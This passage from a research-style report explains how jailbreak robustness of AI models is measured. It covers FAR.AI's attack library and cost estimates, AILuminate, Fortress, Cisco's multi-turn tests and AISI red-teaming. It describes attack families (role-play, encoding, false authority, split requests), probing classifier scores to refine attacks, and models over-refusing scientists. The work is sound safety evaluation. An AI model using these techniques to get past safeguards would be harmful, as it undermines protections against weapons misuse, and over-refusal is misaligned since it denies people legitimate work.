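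Many testers give the grader a rubric, a list of what a harmful answer to a particular request would contain. To write its rubrics, FAR.AI collected ten answers per request from the jailbroken DeepSeek model, discarded those that didn't comply, and merged the main points of the rest. It counted only the harmful points. Such a rubric depends on what a single model knows, so an answer might lose points for reaching the same goal by another route or gain them by repeating one of DeepSeek's mistakes. FAR.AI did not check separately whether answers were accurate, so its results show how often models tried to help, not how useful the help would have been.

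Three automated graders, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, then scored each answer from 0 to 1. The first scored how fully the answer complied, the second how relevant it was, and the third how many of the rubric's harmful points it contained. An attack counted as successful only if the answer scored at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 on the rubric. Requiring all three keeps false alarms low, but one score that is too low can hide a real success.

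Five members of FAR.AI's red team, who were experts in jailbreaking but not in weapons, labelled 600 answers by hand to measure how often the automated graders were wrong. When two of them labelled the same answer, they mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). The graders agreed with the human labels on 89.0 per cent of the answers. They counted 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes (false positives) and missed 23.6 per cent of real successes (false negatives), rising to a third in biology.

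These figures probably overstate the graders' performance slightly. Reviewers relabelled the 84 answers on which the graders and the first labels had disagreed, without seeing either verdict, but nobody rechecked the other 516. Relabelling only the disagreements can raise the measured agreement but can't lower it. Before the relabelling, agreement was 86.0 per cent.

### Correcting the rate for the graders' errors

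Anyone who knows a grader's error rates can use them to correct an observed attack success rate. The observed rate combines the real successes that the grader catches with the failures that it mistakes for successes:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

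Suppose FAR.AI's graders report a rate of 40 per cent. The corrected rate is (0.40 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.236 − 0.023), or 0.377 / 0.741, which is about 51 per cent.

If the graders report a rate of only 2 per cent, the corrected rate is slightly below zero, because false positives alone would produce 2.3 per cent. An observed 2 per cent therefore can't be distinguished from zero. The false-positive rate is itself uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1 to 4.4 per cent, so even an observed 4 per cent could consist entirely of false positives.

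Errors also affect whether a jailbreak passes a threshold. With these error rates, a jailbreak that truly worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent on average, below FAR.AI's 75 per cent threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have missed some jailbreaks for this reason.

The formula gives only an approximate correction, because FAR.AI did not draw the 600 answers at random. It took 400 from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose safeguards had often failed in early runs, and chose them so that the graders had accepted about half as successes and rejected the rest. Of the 206 rejected answers in this group, 58 were real successes. In a full run, the graders would probably reject a much larger share of answers. They would then miss more successes for each one they caught, and the true false-negative rate could be well above 23.6 per cent.

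FAR.AI drew the other 200 answers at random from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. After the relabelling, none of them counted as a real success, so the sample cannot show how often the graders would miss a jailbreak of those two models. FAR.AI's error rates may not apply to a different model, so a team testing one should label a fresh sample of that model's answers.

### When the attacker tries again

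Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Timm and colleagues repeated identical requests and found that blocks at the API vary too. An attacker can exploit this by trying again. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance of success per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
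|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Even if each try has only a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who can make 100 tries will probably succeed at least once. If testers make 100 independent tries and all of them fail, the chance of success per try could still be as high as about 3 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence).

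The formula assumes that the tries are independent, but often they are not. An average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that every request has a 1 per cent chance of getting through. It could also mean that one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do, in which case repeating a refused request achieves nothing. Testers can't tell these cases apart if they send each request only once. They should send each request several times and report both the success rate per try and the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

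Repeating a request also gives graders more chances to mistake a failure for a success. If graders wrongly pass 2.3 per cent of failed attempts and a request counts as successful when any of ten tries passes, about a fifth of the requests that the model always refused would be recorded as successes. FAR.AI's test without jailbreaks found only 17 successes in 1,440 combinations of request and model, which implies that the graders make far fewer mistakes on plain refusals than on the answers that jailbreaks produce.

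In practice, account bans limit how many tries an attacker gets.

### MLCommons and the resilience gap

FAR.AI measures how often attacks succeed. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, measures how much worse a model behaves under attack. Its measure, the resilience gap, is the share of safe answers without an attack minus the share with one. If a model gives safe answers to 80 per cent of harmful requests normally and 60 per cent under attack, its gap is 20 percentage points.

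In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) describe version 0.5, the first draft of the benchmark. They sent 1,200 requests in twelve categories of harm to 39 open-weight text models, whose names they withheld, then applied every attack in their collection to every request. The average share of safe answers fell by 19.8 points, from 79.9 to 60.1 per cent. In the category that covers CBRNE weapons, it fell from 79.9 to 56.4 per cent. In a separate test of five models that accept images as well as text, the average drop was larger, at 25.3 points.

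The gap separates the effect of an attack from a model's ordinary tendency to give harmful answers. It can mislead on its own, because a model that answers every harmful request, with or without an attack, has a gap of zero. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the twelve categories, 6.4 points, but it also had the lowest rate of safe answers before the attacks. Readers therefore need the rates with and without the attacks, which MLCommons also reports.

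The benchmark also gives every attack equal weight, so adding weak attacks makes a model look more resilient. A real attacker would drop the weak attacks and keep the one that works. Goel and colleagues recognise that an attacker only has to succeed once, and say their score is not meant to assess risk.

The grader is a more serious problem. It missed 17.1 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly marked 29.7 per cent of safe ones as harmful, and MLCommons says such error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. The error rate for safe answers also doesn't fit the results. Without attacks, the grader marked about 20 per cent of the text models' answers as harmful, but at that error rate it should have marked nearly 30 per cent even if every answer had been safe. The likely explanation is that Goel and colleagues measured the errors on answers to requests they had altered with attacks,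 and that the grader makes fewer mistakes on answers to ordinary requests. If so, part of the resilience gap comes from the grader rather than the models.

MLCommons seems to have had a similar worry about its next version. In February 2026, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues presented version 0.7 without any scores in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They explain that they had not yet measured the grader's reliability for each family of attacks, and that an average can hide a family on which the grader often fails. MLCommons (2026) therefore says that version 0.7 is not a benchmark release.

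In Version 0.7, a method for classifying attacks, Maple and colleagues divide single-message attacks into four families, according to whether they change the wording, encode the text, openly try to override the rules (for example through role-play), or combine and reorder pieces of a request. Each attack belongs to exactly one family. If testers replace some of their attacks between rounds, a model's score may improve only because the mix of attacks has changed. Reporting a rate for each family lets readers check whether that happened.

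MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* gave the first quarter of 2026 as the target for a full version 1.0, with more accurate grading and public results for named models. In June 2026, MLCommons' website still listed the version 0.5 draft, and the consortium does not appear to have published version 1.0.

### Counting false refusals

FAR.AI's test used only harmful requests, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. To measure how often a safeguard blocks legitimate requests, testers also have to send harmless ones and count the refusals.

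Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark last updated in September 2025, does both. Its public part has 500 harmful requests that experienced red-teamers wrote to get past safeguards. The requests cover CBRNE weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. Each has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject. For example, the harmful request might ask for a plan to repeat a crime, and the harmless one for a historical account of it.

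For each harmful request, experts wrote a rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about what the answer contains. Three models from different companies answer each question, and the majority decides. The share of "yes" answers, averaged over all harmful requests, is the tested model's risk score. A separate model checks whether the tested model refused the harmless requests, and the share refused is the over-refusal score. Lower is better for both scores.

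| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (with reasoning) | 18.1 | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the scores still show how the two measures relate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score in the ranking and refused about a fifth of the harmless requests, while DeepSeek R1 had the highest risk score and refused almost none. Developers can improve both safety and usefulness despite this apparent trade-off. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had a lower risk score than Claude 3.5 Haiku and refused fewer harmless requests.

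The risk score reflects both how often a model gives dangerous details and how many it gives, so it is not an attack success rate. A model that gave half of the dangerous details in every answer would score 50, and so would a model that gave full details for half of the requests and refused the rest. The second model is probably more dangerous, because an attacker can use a complete answer but may get little from half of one.

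The over-refusal score has limits too. A question about the history of a crime is fairly easy to recognise as harmless, but a virologist's question about a failed experiment is much harder to distinguish from an attacker's. Strict biology safeguards are most likely to block users like the virologist, so a model could score well on Scale AI's harmless requests and still be nearly useless to a virology laboratory. To measure how much their safeguards hinder scientists, developers would have to test them on real questions from scientists.

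### What a fixed list of prompts cannot show

Researchers have used standard lists of harmful requests for several years. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, both from 2024, were influential early examples. Such lists become less useful once they are public and developers can train against them. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked well-known jailbreaks too, so they wrote a new version of each published jailbreak using the same technique, rather than copying it word for word.

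Other testers keep part of their material secret. Scale AI holds back some of its prompts. Goel and colleagues disclosed neither their attacks nor the papers they took them from, though they described the attacks privately to the tested models' owners. Secrecy slows the training of models to pass the specific test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the attacks are realistic. Secrecy works less well for closed models, because the test prompts pass through the developer's servers.

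Attackers can use techniques that are not on any test's list. FAR.AI tested 1,500 of the more than 100 million ways to combine the techniques in its collection, and it left out adaptive attacks. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, argues that HarmBench, AILuminate and similar benchmarks test one message at a time and so understate the danger from attackers who refine their attempts.

A fixed list is still useful for repeated tests of the same system. If an attack that consistently failed in March works reliably in June under the same settings, the safeguards have probably got worse, even if the list is incomplete. An improvement is harder to interpret, because the developer may have strengthened the safeguards in general or only blocked the attacks on the list. Testers can check which by adding attacks of the same kinds that the developer hasn't seen.

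## Comparing models under the same known attacks

Companies usually describe their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a new model with the one before it. This can show that a model has improved, but not that it is better protected than a competitor's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, gives this limitation as the reason for testing the leading models of four companies with the same 1,500 jailbreaks.

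FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak counted as universal if it reached FAR.AI's 75 per cent threshold in at least one of the five domains.

### Fifteen hundred attacks from 67 parts

Timm and colleagues took known jailbreaks apart and collected 67 building blocks. Most came from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request and can work alone, such as a role-play or a document for the model to complete. Another 21 add pressure, for instance through a false claim of authority or made-up examples of the model complying. Seventeen change the form of the request by encoding it or turning it into an image, and six are fixed messages that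 the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

Each attack combined one core strategy with some of the other parts. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random. An experienced red-teamer built another 500 from parts that tend to work, without tailoring them to any model or domain. All 1,500 then went through the three-stage screening.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks |
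|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expertise helped more than the counts show, because the expert-guided pool was half the size of the random one. An expert-guided attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert-guided jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, while most of the random ones worked in only one.

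The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Timm and colleagues compared the two methods' average success rates for the two weaker models in each of the five domains, and both methods ranked the ten model-domain combinations almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). Random search therefore seems a good way to find where a model is weak, but it underestimates how easily an experienced person could exploit the weakness.

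FAR.AI's settings did not favour the two models that yielded no universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI first screened them with less reasoning than the other two, which should have made them easier to jailbreak. Their immediate predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreaks, so the result was not limited to one release.

### From a count to a cost

FAR.AI's headline figures are about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each is the amount spent on random search against that model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying each figure by that number gives total spending of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

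A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who tests randomly chosen candidates one at a time:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

This attacker first tests each candidate jailbreak with FAR.AI's eight-request screen. Those that pass go on to a longer test of 103 requests, enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85 per cent of the time and one that works 75 per cent. The researchers also adjust for near-duplicates. Ten jailbreaks that all reuse one idea expose a model less than ten unrelated ones do, so the formula gives a higher cost to the model whose jailbreaks share an idea.

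The two methods can give different results for where a model is weakest. FAR.AI's launch statement gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in cyberattacks, which it calls Grok's weakest domain. The second estimate, which corrects for duplicates, is $206, higher than for any other domain in which Grok broke. Many of the successful cyber jailbreaks probably shared the same parts, which lowers the average cost per jailbreak but raises the corrected estimate.

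The dollar amounts also depend on the attacker's method. Skipping the eight-request screen would raise an attacker's median cost across domains from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried. All the figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

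### What a thousand failures rule out

Where no attack succeeded, calculating the cost would mean dividing by zero, so FAR.AI used a statistical shortcut called the rule of three to calculate a lower bound.

Suppose that a share *p* of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that *n* random draws all miss them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, set that chance to 5 per cent:

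(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

With 1,000 draws, *p* is about 0.3 per cent. If the true share were higher, 1,000 draws would include at least one universal jailbreak more than 95 per cent of the time.

Many jailbreaks could remain undiscovered, because 0.3 per cent of a pool of more than 100 million combinations is at least 300,000. The limit also applies only to random draws from that pool, not to attacks made from other parts or attacks that adapt to the model's answers. The 500 expert-guided attacks cannot lower the limit, because the red-teamer did not choose them at random.

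The calculation also assumes that the test detects every universal jailbreak it includes. If grading errors caused it to miss half, the limit would double to 0.6 per cent.

An upper limit on the success rate gives a lower limit on the attacker's cost. If at most three candidates in 1,000 work, an attacker has to test at least 333 on average to find one that works. FAR.AI puts the cost of such a search at more than $14,200. The true cost could be far higher, and if the pool contains no universal jailbreak for a model, searching it would fail at any cost.

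Timm and colleagues write that they are 95 per cent confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a jailbreak, if one exists. That is too strong, because the bound applies to what attackers would spend on average. If three in 1,000 candidate jailbreaks worked, about 3 per cent of attackers would find one within their first ten tries. The researchers also give the same figure for every model and domain in which no jailbreak succeeded, although the companies charge different prices, so it is a rough benchmark rather than an estimate for any particular model.

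FAR.AI says the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. Comparing $58 with $14,200 exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the two figures come from different calculations. On the second estimate alone, the strongest models still cost at least 139 times as much to break as Grok in chemistry and at least 69 times as much in cyberattacks.

### Biology held where other subjects did not

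The second estimate can also be compared across domains. The table shows it next to the share of plainly worded harmful requests that each company's API rejected before the model wrote anything. The shares are averages over FAR.AI's two sets of requests.

| Domain | Cost to break Grok 4.5 | Cost to break Gemini 3.1 Pro | Requests blocked, Grok 4.5 | Requests blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Requests blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol |
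|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | 39% | 1% | 1% |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | 82% | 99% | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | 6% | 0% | 11% |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | 0% | 0% | 88% |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the cost was over $14,200 in every domain. Anthropic's API blocked every request.

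Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, and the expert-guided attacks found none for Grok 4.5 either. FAR.AI was therefore wrong to say in its launch statement that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain.

The biology safeguards most likely held because all four companies filter biology requests heavily. Google's API blocked nearly every biology request and almost nothing else, and jailbreaks succeeded against Gemini in the other four domains. But API filtering does not explain every result. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every chemical jailbreak although OpenAI's API blocked only about 1 per cent of the plain chemical requests, so its refusal training or a later monitor must have stopped the rest. Grok's API blocked 39 per cent of chemical requests, yet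 chemistry was the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak Grok.

The biology result is less certain because the graders missed a third of real successes in that area. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would usually fall short of the threshold. The problem is probably smaller in practice, because the same graders found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, some biology jailbreaks may have worked well enough to be dangerous without counting as universal.

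### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI also used its collection of attacks to define a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. To meet it, a model's safeguards must prevent every known or easily found jailbreak in the collection from reliably obtaining practical help with CBRNE weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that other developers have described publicly and already use.

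Failing the standard is strong evidence of weakness. FAR.AI's graders rarely mistook a failed attack for a success, so grading errors can hardly explain the 385 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5. Two competitors withstood the same attacks, so better protection was possible. Timm and colleagues recommend layered safeguards, including classifiers that detect warning signs in a model's internal calculations. They add that developers had worked on the strongest systems for more than a year. A company that starts later can copy the published methods but may need time to make them work as well.

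Passing the test means much less than failing it. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because repeated searches against a live model would have cost too much across so many attacks and requests. It also says that such attacks can be particularly effective against well-protected models, so the omission matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Expert red teams have since broken GPT-5.6 Sol. The test also covered only text answers through an API, so a pass doesn't show how a model behaves as an agent that browses the web or runs code.

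The standard also doesn't discourage false refusals, which can obstruct important work. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

Passes may become less informative over time, because developers can get FAR.AI's unredacted report on request and train against the attacks that worked. Drawing new combinations for each round would reduce this problem. The launch statement suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts. That seems a reasonable way to exclude badly protected models, provided officials don't treat a pass as proof that a model is safe.

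### Whether the ranking can be trusted, and for how long

FAR.AI also tests models for developers. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it describes working with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and improve the model's safeguards. FAR.AI therefore has some interest in OpenAI's safeguards looking strong and in keeping the goodwill of companies that give it access.

There is little sign that this affected the results. FAR.AI says Google also fixed problems that FAR.AI had reported, yet Google's model did badly. A separate August ranking by the security vendor F5 (2026) also put Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last among the models it listed.

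The ranking may soon change. Grok 4.7 High, a newer model from the same company as Grok 4.5, ranked third in a later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. FAR.AI promised to add new models to its leaderboard as companies released them, but until it tests those models, readers can infer little about them from its July results.

A company's ranking also depends on the type of attack. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, one of which covers chemical and biological risks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, failing within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 4 Argon may be better protected than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but resisting instructions hidden in a web page is also a different task from refusing a user who asks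 for help making a weapon.

Gray Swan also works for AI developers. It says it funds its public evaluations itself and follows a published conflict-of-interest policy.

### Cisco's test of longer conversations

FAR.AI's attacks follow a script even when they include a follow-up message, whereas Cisco tested models against attackers who change course after a refusal. For a report published in May 2026, Cisco's researchers sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models from five companies. They also ran 1,456 conversations with about five attacks each, or 6,986 in total. The attackers took on personas, reworded refused requests, exploited ambiguity, split tasks into pieces, or escalated gradually.

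| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally secure against single-prompt attacks, but attacks carried out over a conversation succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. Switching on reasoning halved the success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast.

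By contrast, attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded much less often in conversations than with single prompts. Extra turns can't by themselves make a model safer, because an attacker can always send the best single prompt in the first turn. The drop must therefore come from differences in the requests or the attacks. Those differences could also explain part of the increase in other models, so the gap between the two columns does not measure the effect of conversation alone.

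Cisco also counts individual attacks rather than conversations. A conversation with four failed attempts and one success counts as one success in five, even though the attacker got what they wanted. A persistent attacker's chance of eventually succeeding may therefore be higher than the rate in the table. Cisco's margins of error are probably too narrow, because they treat attempts within one conversation as independent when those attempts influence each other.

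The report has further limits. Cisco accepted the success labels that its testing system produced and gives no error rate for them. It tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would have. The results for each category of harm it highlights come from 75 attacks across all 15 models. These categories include murder, human exploitation and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, but none concerns CBRN weapons.

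In July, the Wall Street Journal reported a Cisco test involving biological weapons. According to Constantin's account of that report, Cisco's researchers got information about such weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article's headline gives success rates of up to 88 per cent. That figure probably comes from the May report, where it is the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast across all kinds of harm, not just biological weapons. Cisco does not appear to have published the design of the biological test separately. The July account is therefore evidence that the three chatbots' safeguards can be bypassed, but it does not show how often this happens or how useful the information was.

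Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. Its report advises organisations to commission independent tests of longer conversations if a model's supplier does not publish results. Amy Chang, who leads the company's AI threat research, argued in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) that single-turn scores describe scenarios attackers don't use. This goes too far, since anyone can paste in a published jailbreak, and FAR.AI broke two leading models with scripted attacks. But Cisco is right that persistence helps attackers. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

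### Whether the weakest model sets the risk

FAR.AI concludes from the gap between models that public safety depends heavily on the weakest model people can reach, because a user refused by one model can turn to another. Cisco's results support the idea that attackers gain a lot by switching models, since the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of technique. Averaged across the 15 models, each of the five conversation styles succeeded 20 to 30 per cent of the time, but within each style the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

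*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that an attacker who tries several models may give up, settle for something less serious, or attract attention. But at the prices FAR.AI found, trying a second company's model is cheap. Switching companies may also help the attacker avoid detection, because each company sees only some of the failed attempts.

However, a badly protected model adds little danger if its advice is poor. The risk comes from the most helpful model an attacker can break, which may not be the one with the weakest safeguards. F5's August ranking put Claude Fable 5 first for both capability and security. If the ranking is right, Claude's safeguards still prevented some harm after Grok's had failed, because an attacker who switched to Grok got a less capable assistant. FAR.AI did not measure the difference in capability.

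The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses a similar idea in its draft system for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the most important of the system's four scores is capability gain, which runs from zero to three. A jailbreak scores zero if it gives an attacker nothing they couldn't already get from existing models or tools. The draft covers only cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet.

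Such a rating helps a company decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it would be a bad guide to how much protection to build. If one company leaves its model open, jailbreaks of every equally or less capable model get a lower score. Each company could then point to the others and conclude that its own safeguards make no difference. The best argument for something like FAR.AI's standard is that a common minimum avoids this problem.

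A minimum for hosted models would leave out open-weight ones, which may be the easiest for an attacker to use. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* describes an earlier Cisco test of eight open-weight models, in which attacks over several turns succeeded 26 to 93 per cent of the time. FAR.AI's leaderboard compares only closed models. However, the jailbroken DeepSeek model used for its grading rubrics gave harmful answers in all five domains, though nobody checked the answers' accuracy. If all four companies' models refuse an attacker's biology requests, the attacker could use such a model instead.

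## Expert red teams and adaptive attacks

FAR.AI fixed its 1,500 attacks in advance and did not revise the ones a model refused. Members of an expert red team instead study each refusal, guess which safeguard caused it, and adapt the attack until it works or they run out of time.

AISI has an expert red team, and so does its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, which is part of NIST, has also retested Claude Fable 5. Developers also hire private red teams.

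### How a red team works with a developer

The developer first decides what the testers may see. An ordinary customer has black-box access: they send a message and get back either an answer or a block. Red teams often get grey-box access, which adds inside information about the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the two institutes prototypes of safeguards before release and versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected. It also gave them descriptions of the safeguards' design, known weaknesses, and detailed content rules with specific prohibited requests.

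The testers could also see the scores that Anthropic's classifiers gave each message. An attacker learns much more from a score than from a block. Suppose a classifier blocks anything above 0.5, and a new wording lowers a message's score from 0.95 to 0.70. A customer would see two identical blocks and learn nothing, but a tester with the scores would know the change had helped and push further in the same direction. Testers can also measure the jailbreak tax by comparing the unprotected model's answers with those they get through a jailbreak.

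Access to inside information gives testers an advantage over real attackers. This is justified because testers may have only a few weeks, while attackers are more numerous and have as long as the model is on sale. Inside information partly makes up for the shortage of time, but it also means that the testers' speed can't be used to estimate how fast an outsider would be.

Expert red teams get different amounts of time to test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private organisations got access to the GPT-5.6 models on 3 June 2026 and tested them for more than a month. AISI began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI describes this work as continuing and not tied to any one launch. Testers who stay on from one model to the next already know the company's rules and where earlier defences were weak.

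When testers find a jailbreak, they send it to the developer, whose staff reproduce it and change the safeguards. The testers then attack the new version. Anthropic had daily contact with the government teams during critical periods. Those teams got past early versions of its classifiers with prompt injection, encoded requests and harmful text split into harmless-looking parts. Anthropic fixed some of these weaknesses individually, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, because an attacker who is blocked from using one method can try a similar one. Anthropic also runs public bounties, which bring in more reports from a wider range of people.

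Retesting shows whether a fix blocks more than the reported attack, but a developer may release the model before testers can finish retesting. This seems to have happened with GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests in about six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

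### What AISI has found

By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its most quoted result compares biological misuse tests of two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert jailbroke the older model in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, and the model then complied with 98 per cent of the harmful requests. Jailbreaking the newer model took over seven hours and required a new, more complex attack, after which the model complied with 89 per cent. AISI calls this a 40-fold increase in effort.

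The protection is uneven. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's red-teaming, gave two more comparisons.

| What AISI compared | Fastest break | Slowest break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of harmful request | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
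| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The kind of request made a roughly 30-fold difference within a single model, nearly as much as six months of progress made between AISI's two models. Companies have built some classifiers to catch only one subject, and AISI adds that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to block without obstructing ordinary users. Even in a well-defended subject, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A claim that a model is hard to jailbreak therefore means little unless the tester names the kind of request.

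The GPT-5.5 result suggests that companies have since extended strong protection beyond biology. Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes AISI had needed about a year earlier for harms other than biological misuse. The comparison is loose, because the 10-minute figure comes from an unnamed model and a mixture of harms. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts over many turns.

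Davies tested whether more capable models are harder to jailbreak, using data from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models. Some researchers had hoped that models would become more robust simply by becoming more intelligent, since a more intelligent model should recognise when somebody is trying to trick it. Models that scored higher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, were slightly more robust. FAR.AI, which published Davies's talk, reports an R² of 0.097, which means that a straight-line relationship with capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

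Davies concludes that robustness has improved mainly because companies invested in it, for example by building separate classifiers. This is probably right. AISI's 30-fold difference between types of request to the same model supports it better than the competition's low R² does, because the model is equally intelligent whichever type of request it receives. The low R² could also arise if the models in the competition had similar capabilities, or if GPQA, which Davies calls a flawed benchmark, is a poor measure of the kind of intelligence that helps a model spot a trick.

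### What the hours measure

"Expert hours to first universal jailbreak" measures how long experts work on attacking a system before they find an attack that meets the tester's threshold for universal. It is easy to understand and reflects a real attacker's effort better than a success rate on a fixed list does. But Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric", and AISI is working on better ones.

The time needed to develop an attack depends on the testers' skill. AISI's specialists attack leading models professionally, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. The time also depends on access, since a team that can read classifier scores will usually finish sooner than one that sees only whether a request was blocked. The hours are therefore hard to interpret unless the report also describes the testers' access.

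Prior knowledge may matter most. The 10 minutes AISI needed for the older model did not include the time somebody else had spent inventing the public attack. Without it, the testers might have needed hours for that model too, and the 40-fold increase would have been smaller. Some of the increase therefore reflects whether a usable attack was already available. That is still worth knowing, because real attackers can use available attacks too.

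Luck matters as well. Suppose testers are equally likely to find a jailbreak in any hour of work, however long they have been trying. If two models are equally hard to break, the chance that one search takes at least *r* times as long as the other is:

2 / (1 + *r*)

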